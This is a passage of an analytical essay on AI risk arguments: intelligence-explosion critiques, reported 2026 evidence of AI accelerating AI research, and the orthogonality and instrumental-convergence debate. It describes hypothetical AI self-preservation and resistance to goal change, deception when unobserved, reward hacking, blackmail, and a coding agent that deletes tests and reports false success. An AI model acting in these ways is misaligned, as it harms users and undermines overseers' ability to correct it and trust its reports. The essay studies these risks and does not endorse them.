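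That is a fair demand of anyone who predicts a singularity, but premise 1, that AI capability may jump, requires much less. Five years of progress in one year would leave people little time to react, even if growth then returned to normal.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. He thinks AI systems doing research would face the same decline because it comes from the problem rather than from whoever is working on it.

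He is probably right, but the exponent *b* already allows for this, and the question is whether *a* is larger than *b*. His own example of Moore's law suggests that it could be. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Sustaining this required an 18-fold increase in research effort, or a little over four doublings. In the growth model, those figures imply that *a* is about five times *b*. If research labor had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, progress would have accelerated sharply. The calculation credits labor with gains that also required very expensive factories, so the true ratio is lower. Even so, growth can accelerate despite a large fall in research productivity.

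His objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If the steps that take up nine-tenths of a process's time become instant and the rest stay the same, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Mines, power plants and chip factories will not become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Yudkowsky replies that clever agents look for ways around bottlenecks, and that this is why the world economy has kept growing. They may succeed, but the next-slowest step then limits the speed. The objection therefore makes an unlimited explosion less likely, though it is weaker against a tenfold speed-up.

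Thorstad's point about physical limits has the same weakness. Chips overheat, and transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, so hardware can't improve forever. Yudkowsky answers such arguments by pointing out that a supernova's heat is also finite, yet nobody could survive one in a fireproof suit. Physical limits guarantee that growth will stop somewhere, but not necessarily near human ability.

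Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet computers have not become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

However, whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess and Go usually use the Elo rating, on which a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. A player whose rating rises steadily is therefore improving their odds exponentially. The feedback loop depends on how much each gain in ability adds to the productivity of AI research. If each point on a capability index made research 10 percent more productive, linear progress on the index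 would bring exponential growth in research productivity. Thorstad's examples don't measure how ability affects research productivity, though he is right that nobody should infer an explosion from faster chips alone.

Thorstad is most convincing when he criticizes arguments from a single observation. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out that Alan Turing designed a computer while an average person would have designed nothing important, and concluded that small gains in a designer's ability can bring large gains in what he designs. Thorstad replies that this example comes from one early moment, when the easy discoveries were still available. Similarly, any acceleration that people have observed in 2026 may be real without being the first stage of something much larger.

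### Chollet's older critique

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, an AI researcher who later created the ARC tests, disputed the idea that a system can make itself more intelligent by working on itself. He argued that no general intelligence exists, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. He saw human intelligence as specialized for being human, just as an octopus's is for being an octopus.

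Yudkowsky answered that nobody has to solve all possible problems. Most possible problems involve worlds without any regularity, while the real world has plenty. Human skills carried over to walking on the Moon, even though evolution never prepared anyone for it. So one mind can be much more general than another in the ways that matter, and the theorem doesn't show otherwise.

Chollet also argued that if intelligence gave its owner great power, people with extremely high IQs would be taking over the world, and they aren't. He concluded that surroundings and culture limit what a brain can do. Yudkowsky replied that all human brains have nearly the same design and size, so we can learn little from the differences between people about a mind that thinks a million times faster. AlphaGo Zero took three days to reinvent centuries of Go strategy that no individual could reinvent alone.

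This is a good reply to an argument about what is impossible, but it doesn't show that AI research will progress the way Go did. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games and learn immediately who had won each one. An AI researcher can quickly check whether a program runs faster, but may need a long training run to find out whether an idea makes a large model more capable.

Chollet's best argument is that science already has a feedback loop, because better tools help scientists invent better tools, yet its progress has been roughly linear. He says bottlenecks and the growing burden of training absorb the gains. Yudkowsky broadly accepted this about recent science, but pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially. He blamed human bureaucracies for the linear progress in science but offered little evidence. His stronger argument is that each new scientist must learn from scratch,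 whereas a company can copy a trained AI.

In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of people who discussed their moves online. Yudkowsky used the game to argue that one strong mind can beat a crowd because people combine their thinking so inefficiently. But if a million copies of an AI worked together only as well as Kasparov's opponents did, they would add much less than a million researchers' worth of progress. Copies of one model may also share the same blind spots.

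### From capability to power

Even a successful software loop would first produce capability inside a company's computers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people who fear superintelligence often confuse capability with power, the ability to change the world. They say methods have to become useful products, and organizations then have to adopt them and change how they work, which took decades with electricity. In medicine and other fields where mistakes can do serious harm, safety rules and the need for reliable systems slow adoption further. People can also decide how much access and authority to give an AI.

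If they are right, an intelligence explosion need not cause an equally sudden change in the world, and premise 5, that such a system may do grave harm, becomes less likely. Their argument is strongest for an AI that acts through customers, employers and regulators. It is weaker for one that breaks into computers or manipulates people, because that AI would not need an institution to adopt it first. AI companies can also adopt their own products immediately, and no regulator has to approve each experiment, so slow adoption elsewhere would do little to stop the software loop, though it could delay the money and chips that later rounds depend on.

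### The evidence from 2026

Anthropic estimated that in August 2026, AI systems did 26 percent of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from about 1 percent several months earlier. The estimate is rough because Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work. In September, OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. GovAI's summary includes both reports.

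The rise is steep, but a 26 percent share doesn't imply a large acceleration. If AI did that share of the work instantly and the other 74 percent took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the tasks people lead.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to double the pace of progress. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the company's August risk report concluded that its models had not reached this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic told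 investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that scores on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising 1.9 times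 as fast (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

These results have serious limits. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore can't check the 80 percent figure, which matters most for the feedback loop.

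Staff perceptions are even less reliable. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output, if the code was as good and concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed. More code also does little to speed up a project that is waiting for an experiment to finish.

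METR's result can be consistent with the steady rise of the public Epoch index, because METR's data included three unreleased Anthropic models and covered one developer rather than the whole field. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi thinks the acceleration is real but accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one step at Claude Mythos.

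Twice the old pace also falls short of a self-sustaining acceleration, in which the pace keeps rising without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues calculated in September that this would require each one-point gain on the Epoch index to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared was 9 percent. Over 15 points, about what the index gains in a year, 9 percent per point compounds to make research 3.6 times as productive, but sustaining the acceleration would require research to become about 8 times as productive. They concluded that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough. However, their estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and they thought the productivity gain per point had been increasing.

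They also raise the possibility that AI will improve mainly at the narrow skills that speed up AI research. Programs and benchmark scores are easy to check, so AI may get better at optimizing them without becoming much better at running a hospital or judging a political situation. The loop could then accelerate for a while without producing the broad superiority that premise 2 describes.

Results on a small, well-defined research problem suggest that people still contribute a lot to AI research. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have made the training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each 1 percent gain took about 16 hours of human work, mostly on ideas that failed. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a highly optimized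 version, and they made only small contributions. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no publicly disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the skeptic Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as showing little or no improvement.

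Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that Chan and his coauthors think a year's worth of advances could eventually take weeks, but consider an explosion far from certain. They name shortages of computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns and slow training runs as possible obstacles. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and had little confidence in this conclusion.

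AI is probably speeding up AI research at one leading company, perhaps by a lot. The evidence doesn't yet show that each round of improvement will make the next one faster.

### A smooth loop that looks like a jump

A feedback loop of this kind could surprise people without a sudden breakthrough. In the growth model with *a* = 1.2, capability rises along a smooth curve. If the first doubling takes a year, the software is about 12 times as good after three years. Someone who extends that trend at a constant growth rate will expect it to be about 310 times as good after seven years, but the model gives about 137,000 times, which is more than 400 times the forecast.

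By AI Impacts' method, the software would be only about seven years ahead of its early trend, which is too little to count as even a moderate jump, and the gain would have come in many small steps. A self-improvement loop could therefore produce an intelligence explosion that the main historical test for discontinuities would miss.

The last steps of automation could also have much larger effects than the first. If AI does its share of research instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research can go at most twice as fast when AI does half of the work, ten times as fast at 90 percent, and a hundred times as fast at 99 percent. A company might automate its research steadily for years with modest results, until it automated the last few percent and no longer had to wait for people. Computing power would probably then set a new limit, possibly a much higher one.

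People outside the company would see even less of this progress. They usually learn about a new model when it is released, while the loop runs on models that are still internal. If a company releases a model every six months and its internal progress doubles in speed, each release will improve on the last by twice as much as before. If it holds back its best models for safety or commercial reasons, several rounds of improvement could reach the public at once.

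## Whether better reasoning leads to moral goals

Premise 3 of the argument is that no one can count on a more intelligent system being more moral. Many people expect it to be, because they associate intelligence with reflection and reflection with decency. The usual defense of the premise is the orthogonality thesis.

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and claims that almost every point on it is a possible agent. For example, he says a superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the digits of pi, or making as many paperclips as possible.

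He thinks people find such minds hard to imagine because the human minds they know are so alike. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had very different personalities, but their brains would look nearly identical. Even an alien would probably care about food, injury or its offspring, because it would have evolved, but an AI need not care about any of these.

Bostrom limits the thesis by using "intelligence" to mean only instrumental rationality, and he takes no position on whether a brilliant paperclip maker would be rational in some fuller sense. Armstrong admits in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis is false if taken literally, because some combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible. An agent that wants to be much less efficient won't stay intelligent for long, and one that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't do much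 to pursue it. Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use. These exceptions don't rule out cruel or indifferent goals.

The thesis is also about what could exist, not what would be easy to build. Bostrom points out that even people who knew how to build a superintelligence might struggle to give it the goal they wanted.

Hume's view that reason cannot supply a final goal supports the orthogonality thesis, but the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate people by themselves. Bostrom gives three ways it could still hold. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs. It might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them. Or it might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires.

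### Same beliefs, opposite choices

The standard rule of decision theory keeps beliefs and goals apart in the same way. An agent that follows the rule works out the expected utility of each act it could perform and picks the act with the highest total:

expected utility of act *a* = sum over outcomes *o* of P(*o* given *a*) × U(*o*)

P is the probability of an outcome if the agent performs an act, and U is how much the agent values that outcome. A more intelligent agent estimates P more accurately and thinks of more acts to choose from, but neither improvement changes U.

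Suppose two AI systems manage drug factories, and each must decide whether to ship a batch of medicine that may be contaminated. Both believe there is a 10 percent chance the batch will make patients ill. One values only profit, while the other also values patients' health.

| Outcome | Value to the profit agent | Value to the health agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ship, and patients stay well | 10 | 10 |
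| Ship, and patients fall ill | −20 | −1,000 |
| Destroy the batch | 0 | 0 |

The two agents agree about every fact but choose differently. For the profit agent, shipping is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so it ships the batch. For the health agent, shipping is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91, so it destroys the batch.

Now suppose that both agents get better at chemistry and learn that the chance of illness is 40 percent. Shipping is now worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 to the profit agent, so it destroys the batch too. It does this only to avoid the cost of lawsuits, which is the 20 in the calculation, though an observer might think that it had become more ethical as it became more intelligent. If the agent later finds a way to stop anyone from tracing the illness to the factory, shipping is worth 10, and it ships a batch that it thinks is 40 percent likely to harm people. Greater intelligence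 first improved its conduct and then made it worse, without changing its goal.

The formula illustrates the thesis but can't prove it, because it assumes from the start that U is separate. Armstrong accepts that the thesis is trivially true of an AI with an explicit utility function, since its builders could replace that function. Humans and neural networks have no such separate function. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, add that decision theorists have paid very little attention to agents that revise their utility functions, although one philosopher they quote finds nothing in the formal theory that prevents such revision.

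### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong tries to show that the thesis also holds for agents without a separate utility function. He starts with agents that could exist only in theory and works toward ones that people might build.

AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an agent that maximizes whatever reward signal it receives. No computer could run it, but it would pursue any measurable goal equally well. Armstrong imagines asking an agent like this to design an AI that could run on real hardware and pursue the same goal. If it could, a highly intelligent real-world AI with that goal is possible. Anyone who denies this must believe that, for some goals, a society with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive would still fail to design a capable system that pursued them.

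In the second step, Armstrong argues that if people can build human-level AI at all, they could give it roughly any goal that a person has ever had, including those of saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. They could also make it pursue as an end what people pursue only as a means. Someone with a gun to his head may sort papers or walk dogs with great care, and the threat doesn't make him less clever. A programmer could reproduce this situation within one system, using a simple component that checks progress toward some goal and a clever component that will do anything to avoid punishment from the first.

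Armstrong considers the thesis most vulnerable at the third step, superhuman AI, because the process of building a superintelligence might rule out some goals. But optimists need a stronger claim, that all superintelligences would converge on a small set of moral goals. Armstrong points out that this would have to happen even if the designers foresaw it and did everything they could to prevent it.

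He also imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Someone could connect it to a human-level AI with any goal. That AI would use the oracle to predict the result of each option and pick the best one, so the pair would act as a superintelligence with that goal. If all superintelligences had to converge on moral goals, nobody could build such an oracle.

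The oracle argument is the most persuasive of the three steps, since predicting consequences seems to have little to do with kindness. A believer in convergence could reply that a system must decide what is worth investigating before it can predict well, so an oracle would have goals of its own and might refuse to help. But it would refuse on moral grounds only if those goals were moral, which is the point in dispute. Armstrong says his arguments make the thesis more likely to be true of AI that people could build, but do not prove it.

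### How harmless goals could lead to conflict

Bostrom uses a second thesis, instrumental convergence, to explain why even an AI whose final goal is to count grains of sand might be dangerous. Some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, so intelligent agents with very different final goals are likely to share them.

He describes five. An agent with a goal for the future has a reason to keep existing so that it can help achieve that goal. It also has a reason to keep its final goal unchanged, since a later version with a different goal would stop working toward the current one. Better thinking would improve its decisions, better technology would let it achieve more with the same materials, and more resources would let it do more of whatever it is doing.

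People could interfere with all of these aims by switching the agent off or giving it a new goal, and they own things it could use. Bostrom allows that an AI calculating pi might cooperate with people as long as cooperation produced more digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, its behavior would change immediately, as the profit agent's did when it found a way to avoid lawsuits.

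Even a modest goal might not prevent this. An agent with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to check the number, because each check would make it slightly more certain that there were 32. It would stop if checking required giving up something it valued or if another action had higher expected utility, but a fixed number in the goal doesn't guarantee that it will stop.

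Bostrom also lists many exceptions to the thesis. An agent with reliable advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Intelligence can also stop being useful, as it does for the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock. An agent might change its own final goals so that others could trust its promises. If it has equally powerful rivals, or can't get resources easily, expansion may not be worth the effort. The thesis therefore applies best to an agent with an open-ended goal and no serious rival, and a large jump in capability by a single developer is one way to produce such an agent.

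### The argument from moral truth

The main philosophical case against orthogonality has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks about them.
2. A superintelligence would know these truths.
3. Anyone who knows them is motivated to act on them.
4. So a superintelligence would act morally.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the three premises together the "Moral Realism Tall Order", because all of them must be true and philosophers dispute each one. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in the nature of morality, about 65 percent accepted or leaned toward moral realism (premise 1), and about 41 percent accepted or leaned toward motivational internalism (the basis of premise 3). If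 the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 percent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably smaller. The argument therefore depends on a minority position, though a survey can't settle who is right.

Even if there are moral truths, they may not favor people. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's 2014 book about what would follow if pleasure were the only thing that mattered morally. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to turn matter, including human brains, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram, and it would be acting rightly even though this would kill everyone.

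Realists have a good argument that a superintelligence would know moral truths. An AI able to take over the world would surely understand mathematics and logic. It would have to learn much of this by reasoning, since nobody can see or touch a number, and it isn't obvious why the same reasoning would fail about morality. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet people have used them to discover calculus and, realists believe, to discover that slavery is wrong. An AI would also need to understand human morals well to predict how people would respond to its plans.

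The last point is weaker than it looks, because an AI could know exactly which acts people consider wrong without believing that any of them are wrong. An anthropologist can likewise learn every food taboo in a village without following any of them herself.

The comparison with mathematics is harder to dismiss. However, people can often discover an arithmetic mistake because it leads to a contradiction, while a cruel set of values can be consistent. If reasoning works mainly by removing inconsistencies, agents that start with different values may reason flawlessly and still end up with different values. Realists reply that reasoning also lets people grasp new truths directly.

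Realists often appeal to an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Wednesday, even though he knows he will hate the agony. This seems plainly irrational. Realists infer that a sufficiently intelligent thinker would notice the mistake and start to care about Tuesdays, and that a superintelligence would likewise notice that paperclips aren't worth pursuing for their own sake.

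Bostrom answers that the man may be irrational, but he needn't be unintelligent. He could be superb at prediction and planning, and efficiently schedule all his operations for Tuesdays. The example is good evidence that thinking well may involve more than instrumental rationality, perhaps including wisdom, but it doesn't show that an agent with enough instrumental rationality will acquire those other qualities.

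Philosophers have long disagreed about whether moral knowledge motivates action. Müller and Cannon, citing a 2010 paper by Chalmers, contrast Kant with Hume. Kant held that more rational beings would have better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it, while Hume denied this. If Kant was right, a jump in intelligence should also bring a jump in moral motivation.

Many forms of internalism are too weak to support premise 3. Some philosophers hold only that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and an AI might be neither. Others accept that stronger motives can override the motivation that comes from a moral judgment. On this view, a woman can sincerely believe that she ought to visit her sick aunt, feel some pull to go, and still stay home.

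Dung grants the strongest form of internalism, on which a sincere moral judgment always motivates, and argues that it still wouldn't make a superintelligence safe. His example is the amoralist, who understands moral theory very well, perhaps well enough to be a professor of ethics, but has no inclination to behave morally. Strong internalists usually accept that such people exist but deny that they are really making moral judgments when they call an act wrong. Dung concludes that internalism is a view about which judgments count as moral, not a prediction about what intelligence will cause an agent to do.

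Strong internalism doesn't rule out a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then kills everyone. It only implies that the system didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong. Similarly, a football club might count someone as a true fan only if she attends every match, but this rule doesn't get anyone to attend.

Dung's reply creates a dilemma for the argument. If knowing a moral truth includes being moved by it, intelligence alone may not be enough to know it, and premise 2 is in doubt. If a system can know the truth without being moved, premise 3 is false. To avoid the dilemma, a realist has to say that reasoning about morality produces new motives, as Kant thought. Dung's point about definitions doesn't refute that view, but the realist would have to show that moral reasoning produces such motives in every possible superintelligence, which nobody has done.

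The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung also discusses, makes the more modest suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. Psychopaths, for example, seem to have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. If he is right, an immoral superintelligence might be possible but unlikely, because developers couldn't easily remove a system's moral abilities without damaging its other abilities.

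Dung replies that being good at moral reasoning is different from wanting to act on it. This reply is enough if responding to a moral consideration just means noticing it. If responding also means caring, the reply depends on whether training can produce a system that notices moral considerations without caring about them. Definitions and thought experiments can't answer that factual question.

### Whether "intelligence" changes its meaning

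Müller and Cannon object to the structure of the risk argument, which they divide into two claims: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think each claim is true in one sense of "intelligence", but the two senses differ. The first claim is about general intelligence, the kind people have, which includes the ability to reflect on goals. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the two claims, the conclusion doesn't follow.

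Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo whose only goal is to win. In the usual risk story, it realizes that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet it apparently never realizes that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this limit is arbitrary. The program is dangerous only if it can think about the world beyond the board, and they see no reason why a system that can do this would be unable to question its goal.

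Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could consider whether winning matters most, but he distinguishes being able to consider a statement from being able to conclude that it is true. People can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and the more intelligent they are, the less likely they are to believe it. To an agent that cares only about winning at Go, "better" means "leads to more wins", so if it considers whether mercy is better than winning, it will conclude that it is not.

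The same reasoning explains why the agent would usually keep its goal. If a paperclip-making agent considered preserving ecosystems instead, it could compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce. Switching would normally produce fewer, so it wouldn't switch. Similarly, a committed pacifist would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill, because he can foresee what he would do after taking it.

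Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promise to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The paperclip maker would then change its goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

People sometimes change their deepest goals after reflection, which Müller and Cannon take as evidence that a general intelligence could too. Häggström suggests that people can do this partly because they don't know clearly what their final goals are. Dung's explanation is that humans' final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't reason themselves out of. Neither explanation is fully convincing. Some people starve themselves for a cause, and a person who abandons a cruel ideology doesn't seem merely to have been confused about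 what she already wanted.

Häggström has answered the charge that the argument is invalid by arguing that an agent with a fixed final goal could be intelligent enough to be dangerous and still have no reason to revise that goal. But he concedes that his defense is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal, which would be false if the Moral Realism Tall Order were true. The assumption may also fail because a real system might have many loosely connected tendencies instead of one goal, and reflection could then strengthen some of them at the expense of others.

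He also describes a possibility between the two extremes. An AI's goal might change as the system reflects, like a ball rolling across a landscape. The ball can come to rest almost anywhere if orthogonality is right, but in only one valley if the Tall Order is right. In the intermediate case, there are a moderate number of valleys, some good for people and some terrible, and developers would need to start the system on a slope that leads to a good one.

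Häggström treats the possibility that the Tall Order is true as a reason to lower the estimated risk, though not to zero. Someone who gave it a 20 percent chance, and was sure that the true morality would spare people, would lower their estimate of the risk from bad goals by a fifth. Häggström himself is skeptical of the Tall Order, and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at around 10 percent.

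### Values that evolved with knowledge

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), the systems theorist Francis Heylighen argues that orthogonality may suit mathematical models but doesn't describe real minds. He starts with living things, in which knowledge and values developed together because both served survival. Pain is a sensation, a judgment that something is bad, and a warning of injury. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Animals' values determine what they notice, so they don't first build a neutral picture of the world and then decide what matters.

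Heylighen thinks any real intelligence needs values to narrow down its options. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn and a game lasts about 60 turns, there are 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible games. No computer could examine them all, and the real world offers far more possibilities than chess. An agent therefore needs some way to ignore almost all of them, and Heylighen believes that a system with a single goal and no other values would get lost in the search.

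According to him, language models avoid this problem because they learn knowledge and values from the same human writing. A model asked to finish the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly complete it with "wrong", because that is how people write. If a user asked for a system to maximize paperclip production, he says, there is zero probability that the model would suggest human flesh as a raw material. He also rejects instrumental convergence, partly because an agent that tried to eliminate every obstacle would never finish listing them, since the list would have to include even rust, termites and sunspots.

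Heylighen is right that an agent needs a way to pick out what is relevant, but it needn't be a moral one. Chess programs already beat the best players without examining 10⁸⁸ games, because they learn which positions are promising, and this doesn't require them to care about anyone. A hawk's perception is also full of values, but none of them leads it to spare the mice it hunts. Nor does an agent need to list every obstacle before dealing with the most serious ones, just as a company doesn't need to list every possible competitor.

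His claims about language models are also too strong. Novels, court records and histories are full of criminal plans, yet he thinks it highly unlikely that the models' training texts would include them. Elsewhere he accepts that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss with, and that developers must train models to refuse such steps. If a model can arrive at blackmail this way, learning to write like a person doesn't automatically make it behave well.

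Still, his argument makes Bostrom's strangest examples less likely. In 2012 Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with humanlike values. That was reasonable if programmers would write the goal by hand. Developers of language models instead begin with a vast record of what people praise, fear and condemn, so their systems' goals probably start out much closer to human values than randomly chosen goals would. This helps only to the extent that the systems act on those values, rather than just describe them, and later training doesn't replace them.

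### From possible to likely

Most conceivable goals ignore human welfare, but that doesn't mean most superintelligences will, unless developers choose goals at random. Armstrong expects developers to aim for a small range of goals using particular methods. He thinks the orthogonality thesis matters to them mainly as a warning that if those methods fail, a system's intelligence won't give it good goals.

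Dung gives a reason to think those methods could fail. In reinforcement learning, developers score a system's behavior and adjust the system to earn higher scores. They can use almost any scoring rule, and the system can become very skilled at earning points that have nothing to do with what they wanted. For example, programs that play video games have learned to move in circles forever, collecting rewards without playing the game as intended. Developers also use reinforcement learning on language models, after training them on text.

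These examples are better evidence than paperclip stories because they actually happened, but they have limits. A program going in circles may have no goal in Bostrom's sense, and it can't reflect on what it is doing. Dung leaves open whether every scoring rule could train a system to handle a wide range of complicated real-world tasks. If only some can, that would limit the goals such a system could have. It is also unclear what would count as the final goal of a system trained in another way.

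Premise 3 is well supported as a claim about what is possible, and that possibility is enough to matter when someone wants a system with bad goals. Armstrong points out that designers with immoral aims would use every trick they knew to stop their AI from becoming moral. Even if ordinary training nearly always produced decent systems, the AI's intelligence alone would probably not stop these designers from succeeding.

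## Wisdom, and systems that reject human moral judgments

People who expect a superintelligence to behave well may be thinking of wisdom rather than intelligence, which doesn't supply good goals on its own. How much safer a wise machine would be than a merely clever one depends on why a very capable system might do something most people condemn.

An AI that manages a hospital's organ transplants could be asked to shorten the waiting list and respond by deleting the sickest patients from it. Such a system would be clever, but it would not understand that the list exists to get patients the transplants they need.

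Another system judges well but lacks moral motivation. It knows exactly what those patients would lose and could explain why deleting them is wrong, but it deletes them whenever nobody is watching.

A system that cares a great deal about patients might reason that five of them will die without new organs, that one healthy visitor could supply all five, and that five lives matter more than one. It might then kill the visitor. Nearly everyone would reject its conclusion, even though the system reached it by moral reasoning.

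More wisdom would probably help the system that misunderstood its task. It might not help the indifferent system, and it could make the system with unusual ethics more determined.

### Clever systems that never question the goal

*Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) is mainly about misunderstood goals. Chang describes a coding agent told to clean up a repository, the place where a project keeps its code. The agent deletes the tests, rewrites the documentation, removes inconvenient files and reports success. The repository looks tidier, but the developers no longer have tests to show when the program breaks. Chang compares this to a patient who takes painkillers for a back injury and carries on as usual, so the injury gets worse because no pain warns him.

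Chang uses "intelligence" to mean pursuing a given goal and "wisdom" to mean questioning whether anyone should pursue it. He wants systems to state three assumptions before they act: how far ahead they count consequences, whose interests they count, and which losses would be irreversible. A system must not disregard any of these without saying so.

Chang considers the objection that enough intelligence would produce wisdom, since a sufficiently smart agent would look further ahead and avoid irreversible losses because doing so helps with almost any goal. He concludes instead that wisdom "must be installed, not deduced." He argues that putting more effort into a fixed goal gives a system no authority to question that goal. He also appeals to the orthogonality thesis and points out that language models still flatter their users although they have become far more capable.

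Appealing to the orthogonality thesis won't convince anyone who already doubts it. Flattery persists, which shows that greater capability hasn't eliminated the problem, but Chang doesn't show whether flattery has become rarer. The objection also seems partly right about his own example, since a more intelligent agent would probably realize that developers want to keep their tests.

Even with wisdom installed, somebody must decide whose interests count and how far ahead to look. Chang's system would refer hard cases to people with legitimate authority, and he doesn't claim that a machine could work out the final moral truth of every case. If the system had better moral insight than those people, it would need their agreement before acting on that insight.

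### Machines that monitor their own thinking

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) describes wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that calculation can't solve. These include problems where the values at stake can't be compared on one scale, where the future is too uncertain for anyone to list the possible outcomes, or where the decision will change what the person making it wants.

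One of their examples is a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because the colleague knows more about a patient's history. "Trust knowledgeable experts" is a useful rule, but so is "trust your judgment", and the cardiologist has to know which one to follow. This takes metacognition, which means monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. People use metacognition to find the information a rule needs, choose between rules that conflict, and reject a rule when following it would have an absurd result.

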